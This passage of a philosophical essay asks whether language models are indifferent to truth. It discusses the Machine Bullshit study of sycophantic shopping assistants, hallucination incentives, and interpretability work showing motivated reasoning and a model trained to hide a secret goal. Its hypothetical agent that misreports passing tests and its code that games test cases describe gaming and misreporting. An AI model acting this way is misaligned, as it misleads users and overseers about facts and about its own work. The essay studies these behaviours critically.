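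*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as people, finds the same gap in work by Grindrod. He applies the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that words have truth conditions when they do their job through a mapping between the words and the world. Grindrod thinks that language models use such a mapping when they produce words. The overview replies that, even if he is right, the theory doesn't establish whether a model uses the mapping intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model. Selection may likewise have given a chatbot a misleading manner, but the chatbot intends to mislead only if that manner comes from something like a belief about what the reader thinks and a desire to change it, neither of which the hoverfly has.

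### What the intentional stance attributes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to credit a system with beliefs and desires without first finding them inside it. As Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*, Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics. We can take the design stance and expect a thing to work as its designer intended, as when we trust an alarm clock to ring. Or we can take the intentional stance and work out what the thing ought to believe and want, then expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, we expect a thirsty animal that can see a pool to go and drink, unless it believes a predator is nearby.

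Dennett thinks that a system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, provided that no other feasible method would predict it as well. A chess computer qualifies, since the only practical way to play against it is to work out what it wants and what it expects you to do. Frankish calls this kind of theory shallow. Deep theories treat beliefs and desires as internal states that cause behaviour, so on a deep theory a system could behave exactly like a believer without being one. Frankish uses a shallow theory partly because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt.

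Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT by asking about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. ChatGPT replied that Balzac had married Ewelina Hańska in 1850, in Berdychiv in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on the day of his wedding, and it answered no. This answer is easy to predict if we suppose that ChatGPT believes the wedding was in Berdychiv and wants to answer the question. We can't use physics to predict the answer of a system with billions of parameters, and knowing that it was designed to chat tells us only that it will give some suitable reply. Frankish nevertheless concludes that models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

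Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that the stance supports the view that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They think we predict its behaviour badly if we suppose that it wants to convey the truth. If we suppose that it hallucinates, we will try to correct what it "sees", which they say has had little success. If we treat it as a hard bullshitter, they think we will be better at spotting when it is likely to go wrong. The Balzac answers don't favour any of these views, because a system that wanted to tell the truth and one that wanted to sound convincing would both have given them. The fake court cases of 2023 favour the hard bullshit view over the others.

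But Dennett's rule of parsimony is that we must not attribute richer beliefs and desires than we need for prediction. It may be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but it can't tell rooms and boilers from anything else, so we shouldn't say it believes that the room is too hot. A desire to give a fitting reply is enough to predict the fake cases, and adding a desire to pass for something with beliefs and intentions doesn't improve the prediction.

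If the chatbot had the further desire to pass as a being with beliefs and feelings, it should claim to have them when asked about itself. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a language model that instead describes itself as having the ability to process language, recognise patterns and generate responses. The paper suggests that developers have fine-tuned most models to answer this way. If so, the answers tell us little about what models are like inside, but they are good evidence that the training didn't favour passing as a person at every opportunity.

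"AI and World Models" also objects to the stance itself. People instinctively assume that anything able to converse with them has a mental life, which the paper considers a dangerous mistake about language models. That is a good reason not to trust the instinct, but Dennett's test is stricter than the instinct because it requires an attribution to keep producing correct predictions. A user who thinks a chatbot is fond of her may expect it to ask next week how her interview went, and her prediction will fail if the chatbot has kept no record of the conversation.

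Language models may also fail the test because their apparent beliefs are unstable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the stance is often useful, but notes that a model's beliefs change easily with the context and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If Frankish had first asked for help with a comic novel in which Balzac marries in Rome, ChatGPT would probably have said the wedding was in Rome. A human co-author would do the same, but she would still tell you afterwards where the real wedding took place. To use the stance on a model, we have to check which of its answers stay the same when the context changes.

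On Dennett's view, if we need to attribute a goal to a system to predict its behaviour, the goal is the system's own, and it couldn't be the system's own in any deeper sense. Keshet disagrees. He argues that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how a model operates, and that adding randomness to how it selects words doesn't make the selection a choice. He is right about the randomness, since a die doesn't decide which number it lands on. But a complete description of a person's neurons wouldn't show that she had no goals, and Frankish observes that neural mechanisms produce our utterances too. Keshet is also concerned with the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. Hard bullshit may require less, since a four-year-old can intend to trick her brother before she is old enough for us to hold her fully responsible for it.

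### Routledge on what a chatbot is for

Routledge denies that ChatGPT has the kind of goal a bullshitter needs. In Times Higher Education, he argues that Frankfurt's concern was moral. Institutions depend on respect for truth, and the bullshitter threatens that respect by pursuing some ulterior motive without regard to what is true. Indifference without such a motive isn't enough, he says, because someone rehearsing a play or singing a lyric is indifferent to the truth of the words, and nobody would call that bullshitting. He argues that chatbots have no motives that threaten truth either. He grants that they have biases, some of them from their owners' politics, but points out that bias doesn't require indifference, since a partisan historian may believe every word she writes.

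Actors and novelists aren't bullshitting, because they don't put their words forward as true. An actor has plenty of motives, such as getting better parts, so the examples of the actor and the singer don't show that the motive is what matters. To test Routledge's claim, we need someone who asserts something without caring whether it is true and without much of an ulterior motive. Fania Pascal comes close, since she perhaps only wanted to sound colourful, and Frankfurt treats her remark as bullshit.

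Routledge also argues that a model can be accurate even if it only picks probable words. A compass needle responds only to the earth's magnetic field, yet it helps us find geographic north. Similarly, a model that picks a probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" will complete a true sentence. Routledge says that how well this works depends on the training data and the fine-tuning. Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that likely text is often true, but they regard its truth as a by-product of sounding convincing, much as a heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood.

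Whether it is a by-product depends on what gives a thing its function. Routledge distinguishes several philosophical models of function, drawing on Wright and on a 2010 book by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. He argues that we can learn something about the functions of language models from why the Glasgow critique fails.

Wright's conditions support the comparison with the compass. People make and carry compasses because the needle helps them find their way, so that is the compass's function, even though the needle responds only to magnetism. Likewise, ChatGPT predicts the next word, but it doesn't follow that its function is to predict words or sound human. What we say about function also depends on whether we mean the model's parameters or the product. Particular parameters have the values they do because those values improved the model's predictions or pleased a rater, while ChatGPT as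 a product exists because people use it, many of them to find things out.

Houkes and Vermaas connect an artefact's function with a use plan, a series of actions that someone can carry out with the artefact to reach a goal. Roughly, an artefact has a function on their account only if people have good reason to believe that it can do the job, and its designers chose it for that job and told users how to use it. A dowsing rod doesn't have the function of finding water, because nobody has good reason to think that it can. ChatGPT has many use plans. A father who wants a bedtime story about a dragon doesn't need it to be true, but Frankish needed the truth about Balzac's wedding. "Imitating human speech" describes neither job well. Looking up court cases with ChatGPT in 2023 was perhaps more like dowsing, but on this account a program can acquire a function by becoming reliable enough to justify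 users' trust.

This undermines the first step of the argument for hard bullshit, since imitation is then at most one of ChatGPT's functions. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT cares about truth, because the goals in a use plan are the user's. A tool such as a compass can serve those goals reliably without having any of its own.

### The evidence for beliefs and desires

Deep theories require us to look inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. One of their main examples is a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Most of the moves it produced were still legal. The researchers then trained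 a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers had rewarded the Othello model only for predicting the next move, but keeping track of the board helps with that. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that the first stage of training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but the Othello model shows how indirect pressure can have a similar effect. The result also makes it harder to argue that a system whose training favours plausible text can't be keeping track of the facts. But a system could keep track of the facts without trying to report them, as a liar does.

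The evidence about action is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting its goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They contrast their approach with Cappelen and Dever's more direct argument that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states, and finds good reasons to view many AI systems as agents on that definition. It allows that a model that answered different users inconsistently might lack real beliefs and desires. "Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models" finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

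These verdicts are about different things. A system has a desire in the thin sense if it ranks outcomes, as a chess computer does. Intending to mislead someone about one's agenda takes much more, including some representation of what that person believes. Evidence that a model keeps track of an Othello board doesn't yet show that it keeps track of what its reader thinks of the model.

### The same question for four systems

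Language models are now trained in quite different ways, though people in this debate often treat them as a single kind. We can ask each kind Ana's question about the last bus. She is sure it leaves at eleven, but the timetable she has pasted in lists it at half past nine.

A model trained only to continue text may not answer Ana. It could add a second passenger's complaint about the drivers, because web pages often continue that way. Any answer it gives is likely to be accurate if the text reads like an official enquiry service, and less so if it reads like a tall story. Its only plausible goal is to continue the text it is given, not to inform or mislead Ana.

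A model rewarded for pleasing answers is more likely to agree that the bus leaves at eleven if raters liked being agreed with. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* finds bullshit-like output where models "optimise for sounding right over getting right", which fits this model well, though the essay doesn't attribute attitudes to models. This is the most promising candidate for hard bullshit, but the model seems to have too little agenda of its own to be hiding one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes the objectives of sycophantic models as "completely at the mercy of the user". If Ana changes her mind, the model agrees with her just as readily, whereas a con artist who flatters his victim wants something for himself and keeps wanting it when she changes hers.

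If a program instead rewards the model only for answers that match the timetable, Ana's confidence doesn't affect the reward. *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, a personal website's response to the Glasgow paper, objects that developers now reward models directly for correct mathematics and code. If so, training no longer always aims at normal-sounding replies rather than at information. By the reasoning that was supposed to show that ChatGPT has the goal of seeming like a speaker, a model trained this way has the goal of being correct.

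This conclusion is limited because it can be unclear which goal training has produced. Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar case in frogs. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Selection might have given it a detector of flies or of small dark moving things, since catching either would have fed its ancestors. In training, being correct and satisfying the checker usually coincide, but a model could satisfy a careless checker by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Its goal might then be to pass the tests. A reward for correct sums may also have little effect on how it answers questions about Balzac.

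By 2026, developers were also running language models as agents that plan a task, use software tools, check the results and keep working for hours. Suppose the bus company asks such an agent to rebuild its website. The agent reads the files, writes some code, notices that the Sunday buses are missing and goes back to find out why. These steps are hard to explain except as a way of getting the website to work. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar point about an agent that organises a party. Without the goal of holding the party, little would connect the agent's many conversations that day or explain why the party gradually took shape. On theories such as Dennett's, this kind of sustained behaviour is better evidence of a desire than any single reply in a chat.

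"From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms" sets a higher standard for agency by requiring an objective that arises within the system. It suggests that systems may have to learn by interacting with the physical world to develop one. Even bacteria and the Venus flytrap can have behaviour organised around objectives of their own, while the website agent got its objective from the bus company. This difference is real, but it doesn't determine whether something can deceive. A flytrap has its own objective but can't intend to mislead anyone about it, and a spy can deceive people even if his whole mission came from his superiors.

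The website agent has to pay attention to facts when it writes code, because broken code won't run whatever the agent says about it. But suppose its final report tells the manager that all the tests passed, and it says this because reports of success tend to satisfy managers. Then the manager's false belief serves the agent's purpose, as the leader's false belief serves the hoaxer's. If the agent skipped half the tests and still has a record of doing so, however, the report looks more like a lie than like bullshit. It is easier to argue that the agent has goals than that the chatbot does, but harder to argue that the agent is indifferent to the truth.

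Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore can't attribute to a model only the goal of seeming like a speaker. If selection is enough to give a model that goal, it also gives the model the goal of answering correctly wherever training rewarded correct answers. If predictive success is enough, we have to attribute a desire for truth whenever that predicts the model's answers better. If neither is enough, the model has no intention to mislead anyone. They could reply that a bullshitter can aim at accuracy as long as it serves her, like the press officer who checks her figures only because reporters will. We would then need to know whether a model still gives Ana the correct answer when she wants a different one.

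## What measurements of models show about indifference to truth

If a model gives Ana the right time even when she hopes for a different one, its answer depends on the timetable. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley ran a similar test thousands of times in 2025, with shoppers instead of bus passengers. Their paper, *Machine Bullshit*, also proposes the Bullshit Index, a number that measures how indifferent a model is to truth.

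### The shopping assistant

Most of Liang and colleagues' evidence comes from Marketplace, a set of 1,200 scenarios in a simulated online shop. A customer choosing between three products, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners, asks a language model which of them have a feature she needs. She can see only the prices, while the model also has a list of features. They made three versions of each scenario, 3,600 in all, listing the feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. They chose the cheapest product because good news about it would please the customer most.

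The researchers tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of post-training that makes highly rated answers more likely. In this study, the training rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. Another language model classified each reply as claiming that the product had the feature, claiming that it didn't, or leaving the matter open.

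In one scenario, the customer needs a microwave with a quick-start button. Two of the microwaves have one, at $471 and $566, and the list doesn't specify whether the cheapest, at $377, does too. Before the training, Llama-3-8b wrote that this was unclear, then recommended the $566 microwave because it had mixed up which of the two with the button cost more. After the training, it wrote that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest. Only the second reply resembles bullshit, although the first contains a plain mistake.

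The table gives the share of Llama-3-8b's replies that claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

| Entry on the assistant's list | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the list didn't specify the feature, the model left the matter open in 62.3 per cent of its replies before the training and 9.7 per cent afterwards. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. In these cases the trained assistant is like the used-car salesman who promises new brake linings without having looked. When the feature is absent, the assistant is closer to Louise, who has the relevant information about Chicago's weather and says the opposite to sell an umbrella.

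The trained model didn't ignore the list completely, since it still claimed the feature more often when the product had it. Liang and colleagues measured the association between the list and the model's claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training. Their description of the trained model as "largely indifferent" seems fair for this shop. But the models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded them for pleasing customers who couldn't check what they heard. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* reports that the misalignment drops drastically if raters see a simulated outcome of the conversation before they rate it. So how closely the model's claims follow the facts seems to depend a good deal on what the raters know.

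### The Bullshit Index

Cramér's V compares the assistant's claims with the facts on its list, whereas the Bullshit Index compares them with what the model believes and so needs a measure of belief. Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether it believed that the product had the feature, and told it to answer with a single digit, 1 for yes or 2 for no. They estimated the strength of this belief from the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

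Call this belief p, a number between 0 and 1. Call the claim y, which is 1 if the reply to the customer presented the statement as true and 0 if it presented it as false. The index is one minus the size of the correlation between them:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, and m₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false. s is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true.

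Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others a probability of 0.1, so s is 0.4. It asserts all five of the likely statements and three of the unlikely ones, so q is 0.8. Its average belief is 0.6 in the eight statements it asserted and 0.1 in the two it denied. The correlation is 0.5 / 0.4 × √0.16 = 0.5, and the index is also 0.5. The table shows how the index changes with what the model asserts.

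| Statements the model asserts | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The five it believes | 1 | 0 |
| The five it disbelieves | −1 | 0 |
| The five it believes and two others | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The five it believes and three others | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The five it believes and four others | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All ten | Undefined | Undefined |

Systematic lying and honesty both give an index of 0, because a liar's claims depend on her beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. This agrees with Frankfurt's view that liars keep track of the facts. We can tell lying from honesty by whether the correlation between beliefs and claims is positive or negative.

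If a model asserts everything, the correlation is undefined because its claims never vary. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't give a rule for this case, or explain how the index counts replies that leave the matter open, although y can only be 0 or 1. An index of 1 would be consistent with the scores of models that assert almost everything. With a thousand statements instead of ten, half of them at each probability, a model that denied only one of the unlikely ones would score about 0.97. But an honest model would also assert everything if we asked it only about things it believed, so it would get the same index of 1. The index is therefore informative only if the model disbelieves some of the statements in the test.

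In the Marketplace scenarios, the index rose from 0.379 before the training to 0.665 after it. For the ten statements, this is roughly the difference between asserting two of the five that the model disbelieves and asserting four. Claims increased especially where the measured belief was weak. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it.

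### What the index presupposes

The measure of a model's belief is itself based on an answer the model gives. Comparing that answer with what the model tells customers is a little like comparing a visiting politician's anonymous questionnaire with his speech to a crowd. We would trust the questionnaire because he has no reason to flatter anyone there. But the model's answers may differ because training rewarded its conversations with customers and never rewarded single digits, which doesn't show that the digits express what it really believes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities used in this measure may not fully capture the model's uncertainty, and critics of deception detectors point out that a model's apparent beliefs can also change with the context.

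Even with a perfect measure of belief, the index would be undefined for some bullshitters. Suppose the politician has no idea whether any town's people made it what it is, and gives the statement a probability of 0.5 everywhere. Frankfurt would call him a bullshitter, but his beliefs have a standard deviation of zero, and the formula divides by that number. His claims don't vary either, since he says the same thing in every town. The index works better for Louise, who has a definite belief about the weather. Over many sales, it approximates the test that Stokke and Fallis apply to her, which is whether a speaker would make a claim for the same reasons if she thought it false.

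The test concerns her reasons, but the index measures only a pattern. A model that chose each claim by tossing a coin would score close to 1. We would have no more reason to call it a bullshitter than to call the random sentence generator one, since it isn't trying to please or persuade anyone.

This matters for the claim that chatbots bullshit because they cannot care. A chatbot without beliefs has no index. If it has beliefs, the index measures how closely its claims follow them, which may be quite closely. On the absence reading, a system without cares is indifferent to truth before and after any training, so its indifference could not have risen from 0.379 to 0.665. The results fit better with the revised reading, on which a system is indifferent to the extent that the truth doesn't guide what it says. Cramér's V is more useful than the index for measuring this, because it compares claims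 with facts and doesn't require beliefs, so it could be calculated even for the speaking clock, which would score very high.

Liang and colleagues argue that AI systems can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. To support this, they attribute an "effective belief" to a model based on how it represents reality, and an "effective intent" based on which outcomes it prioritises. The index is relevant only to the belief. They take the intent to be satisfying the customer, and the evidence for it is that training for satisfaction shifted the model's claims toward ones that satisfy customers. This is good evidence of what the training selected for. But their definition of bullshit mentions an intention to manipulate the audience's beliefs, and the shop experiment doesn't test whether the model represents what the customer believes, or whether it would act differently if she could see the list. A model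 could have learned that "yes" earns a better rating than "no" without representing her beliefs.

Liang and colleagues also calculated the index for two larger models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which scored 0.952 and 0.987. These scores are near the maximum, but they come from a different test, BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 assistants, such as a car seller or a financial adviser. The researchers kept only scenarios in which the instructions revealed a fault in the product, and measured whether the assistant disclosed it. Failing to disclose a fault is different from denying it. A model that accepts its instructions should believe that nearly all the faults are real. If its beliefs hardly vary, a high index is unsurprising even when the model discloses most of the faults, because the correlation between its beliefs and its disclosures can still be close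 to zero.

The published correlations for the two models also don't match their indexes. They are −0.48 and −0.13, which would give indexes of 0.52 and 0.87. The likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since every correlation in that table is ten times too large for the index beside it. The Marketplace comparison remains the better evidence because it tests the same model twice on facts that vary.

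### Counting misleading text

*Machine Bullshit* also counts four kinds of misleading text, which it adapts from a book by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West:

- Empty rhetoric sounds good but adds nothing, as when an assistant says that a red car combines style, charm and adventure.
- Paltering uses true statements to mislead, as when it mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but omits the high risks.
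- Weasel words avoid a firm claim, as when it says that studies suggest a product may help in some cases.
- Unverified claims present something as fact without evidence, as when it promises that drones will shorten delivery times.

After training on human feedback, paltering in the Marketplace replies increased by 57.8 per cent and unverified claims by 55.6 per cent, while the increases on BullshitEval and on a set of political questions were all below 10 per cent. In a statistical model of the quality of customers' purchases, the estimated harm from paltering also nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 points, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same.

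It isn't obvious that these all measure indifference to truth. Someone who palters has to pick out the true statements that will mislead, so an assistant that mentions the returns and leaves out the risks may be using accurate information selectively, like the candidate who answers a question about the mine with checked facts about the valley. The weasel words raise a different problem. The judging model's instructions list qualifiers such as "might" and "could" as signs of them, but honest speakers also use these words when they aren't sure. One assistant in the study warned a customer that a supplement wasn't fully tested and that some people might have mild side effects, which matched the information in its instructions.

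People found the categories hard to apply too. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each of 30 replies for each kind of bullshit. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judging model matched the majority in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and always did when at least eight of the ten agreed. In a second study, 300 people read the model's reasoning before deciding whether they agreed with it, and they did in about nine in ten judgements. Liang and colleagues admit that reading the reasoning first probably influenced the participants. The counts are therefore reasonable for blatant cases but rather uncertain for the rest.

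Prompts also changed the counts. Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason in writing before it answered increased its empty rhetoric and paltering. Asking models to serve both a customer and a company with its own interests generally increased all four kinds. A human employee in that position might also choose her words more carefully, without caring any less about the truth.

Other researchers have measured quite different things under the name "bullshit." *Measuring Bullshit in Language Games Played by ChatGPT* had the chatbot write scientific articles on subjects in which it had no competence, as reference texts for studying the language of bullshit. A more recent test, described in SourcePulse's *bullshit-benchmark*, gives models nonsensical questions and has a panel of other models judge whether they reject the questions. Neither compares a model's statements with its beliefs. A chatbot that answers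 a nonsensical question as if it made sense may have been fooled, or may have taken the question as a joke, rather than being indifferent to truth.

### Guessing

Training can also lead a model to say false things without teaching it to please anyone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up for much the same reason that students guess in exams. The first errors come from learning to predict text. If a model can't distinguish a person's correct birth date from other plausible dates, some of the dates it produces will be wrong. The errors persist because most tests of models reward guessing.

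Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a one in five chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If the test subtracted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely than not to be right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the most influential existing tests, which they think would do more good than adding new tests for hallucination.

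*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds the same incentive in training on human preferences, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

A student who guesses on a test cares whether her answer is right, because she wants the point. She picks the answer that seems most likely to be true but hides how unsure she is. A test that rewards correct answers pushes a model to do the same, whereas the satisfied shoppers rewarded Llama for saying yes. The Bullshit Index separates these cases, but it doesn't penalize the guesser for hiding uncertainty. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to five statements and 0.4 to five others, then confidently asserts the first five and denies the rest, its index is 0. Its claims follow its beliefs perfectly, even though it presents something close to a coin toss as fact. Fallis's older account, which is based on the speaker's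 evidence, would count against the guesser here.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. Even if the proof is right, it doesn't follow that models are indifferent to truth, since a speaker who says only what she believes can still be mistaken.

The same distinction helps reconcile two claims about human feedback. In *Are LLMs Natural Born Bullshitters?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Anand Vaidya suggests that models left to themselves are natural bullshitters, and that only human feedback has reduced their tendency to hallucinate. Liang and colleagues found that human feedback made their models bullshit more. Vaidya is talking about how often models say false things, while the index measures whether they say what they believe. The feedback may also have differed. A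 rater who catches an invented fact can mark it down, but a customer who sees only the prices can't check a claim that the cheapest microwave has a quick-start button, and will be pleased to hear it.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for indifference in how a model produces its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with components called features that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They can draw a partial diagram of how the model reached an answer by tracing how these features affect one another. They test the diagram by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model and checking whether its answer changes as predicted.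 They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a number. Their diagram of Haiku's computation showed no sign of a real calculation. They call this "bullshitting in the sense of Frankfurt", by which they mean making up an answer without regard for the truth. By contrast, when the problem required the square root of 0.64, the diagram showed Haiku computing the square root of 64.

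In a third version, the user said he had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, Haiku changed its working to reach that answer. The same hints didn't change its answer for the square root, which was always correct. Lindsey and colleagues call the third case motivated reasoning and use Frankfurt's word "bullshitting" only for the first, but I think the third resembles his bullshitter at least as much, because the user's hopes determined the number, just as Ana's confidence might determine the time of her bus.

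The evidence for the third case is also stronger. Suppressing the features for the hint changed the answer, whereas the conclusion about the guessed cosine depends on not finding a calculation in an incomplete diagram. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku may have done something they couldn't see. For example, it could have favored values near 1 or −1, since cosines are most often close to those, and such a guess would show slight regard for the truth.

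The remark about the calculator may be a better example of bullshit than the number, because it misdescribes what Haiku was doing, and Frankfurt thought that bullshitters misrepresent what they are doing. But Haiku could have produced the remark without intending to hide anything, simply because people who write down the cosine of a large number have usually just used a calculator, and the model learned from their text. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer without checking it by other means.

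Another experiment found a mechanism that makes Haiku less likely to make things up. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Features associated with being unable to answer seem to be active by default in a conversation. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features associated with known answers suppress them, and Haiku answers basketball. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, Haiku named an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes expressed uncertainty.

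So whether Haiku answers depends partly on an internal signal about what it knows, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. But the signal seems to track whether the person in the question is familiar, and Haiku can be familiar with a person without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and suppressing them enough made Haiku decline to answer. People make the same mistake when a familiar name in a quiz question persuades them that they know the answer. The experiments also had limitations. The researchers often had to change the features by large amounts, and strengthening the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

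The paper's most suggestive case for hard bullshit is a model that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters, and such programs can have odd biases. Marks and colleagues' model was trained on texts describing a number of these biases and learned to give answers that fit them, including some that its training had never rewarded. Asked for the top law schools, it would list them and then remind the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, because, according to those texts, reward models gave such reminders high scores. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed such features, the share of completions that mentioned 911 fell from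 42 to 6 per cent.

The training had also penalised the model for mentioning these preferences, and the model kept them secret when users asked. It therefore had something like an aim unrelated to informing the user, and it concealed that aim. Neither was true of the cosine. The researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so the result shows that training can produce this behaviour, not that it usually does. The model may also have kept the preferences secret because its training had discouraged certain words, and it may have had no view about what the user would think if she knew.

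### Representing the truth, following it and caring about it

Finding that a model contains information about what is true does not rule out that the model is indifferent to truth. The shopping assistant, for example, seemed to retain much of this information after its training, but what it said depended less on that information.

There is fairly good evidence that models represent whether statements are true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, so the result may not extend to every model or kind of question.

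Other researchers train probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, the same method used to recover the Othello board. A successful probe shows that the activity contains something correlated with truth. This could be truth itself, or it could be how often people repeat a statement, which would work equally well until the probe was tested on a popular myth. Even if it is truth, the model may not use that information.

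Researchers can show that a model's output depends on a representation only by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes too. The 2024 study that Williams and Bayne cite did this for truth and falsity, and the experiment with Michael Batkin did it for the known-answer features. But an effect in one setting may not occur in another. A model's output may depend on its representation of truth when it is sorting statements into true and false, but on the customer's wishes when it is selling her a microwave.

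None of these experiments shows that a model cares about the truth. To find out whether the press officer cares about her figures, we would have to see whether they stay accurate when no reporters check them. A similar experiment would test whether a model stays accurate where accuracy was never rewarded. Even that would not amount to caring in Frankfurt's sense, which includes wanting to keep wanting the truth. Vaidya suggests that we write "care*" for whatever models do in place of caring, much as we say that a car runs without supposing that it has legs. Such experiments could establish care* if it means only that the truth reliably guides what a model says, but they can't show whether that is enough for caring.

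The shopping experiment may still bear on the weaker version of the capacity reading, on which a speaker is indifferent to truth if it can adjust what it says to the truth but doesn't. Before the training, Llama-3-8b adjusted what it said to the truth fairly well. Its later answers to the separate questions about belief suggest that it still could, yet it told most customers that the cheapest microwave had the button. If indifference requires only that ability, the trained model was indifferent in much the way a person can be, though the experiment doesn't show whether it was speaking or wanted anything from the sale.

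## Whether there can be bullshit when the machine is not a bullshitter

Suppose the trained shopping assistant wasn't speaking and wanted nothing from the sale. A customer who bought a microwave because the assistant's answer wrongly listed a quick-start button would probably still call that answer bullshit. She might be right, because people use the word for texts as well as for what speakers do. The answer could be bullshit because of a fault in the words, the process that produced them, or the conduct of the people who built and used the program.

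### Text that nobody can make clear

G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), noticed that the Oxford English Dictionary gives the noun two meanings: nonsense or rubbish, and trivial or insincere talk. Frankfurt's account is closer to the second, since whether talk is insincere depends on the speaker's state of mind. Cohen was interested in the first, which he had found in academic writing. People can produce nonsense in any state of mind, even when they are completely sincere.

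He compares bullshit in this sense with falsehood. We explain what a liar is by saying that he aims at falsehood, rather than explaining falsehood as whatever liars aim at. Similarly, we could first say what makes a text bullshit, and then call someone a bullshitter if he aims at such text or tends to produce it. An honest person can then utter bullshit without realising it, and someone trying to produce bullshit can talk sense by accident.

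Cohen was most interested in bullshit that is obscure and that nobody could make clear, because any clear version has a different meaning. This is why people defend Hegel against the charge of bullshit by trying to show that what he wrote makes sense, rather than by offering evidence that he cared about the truth.

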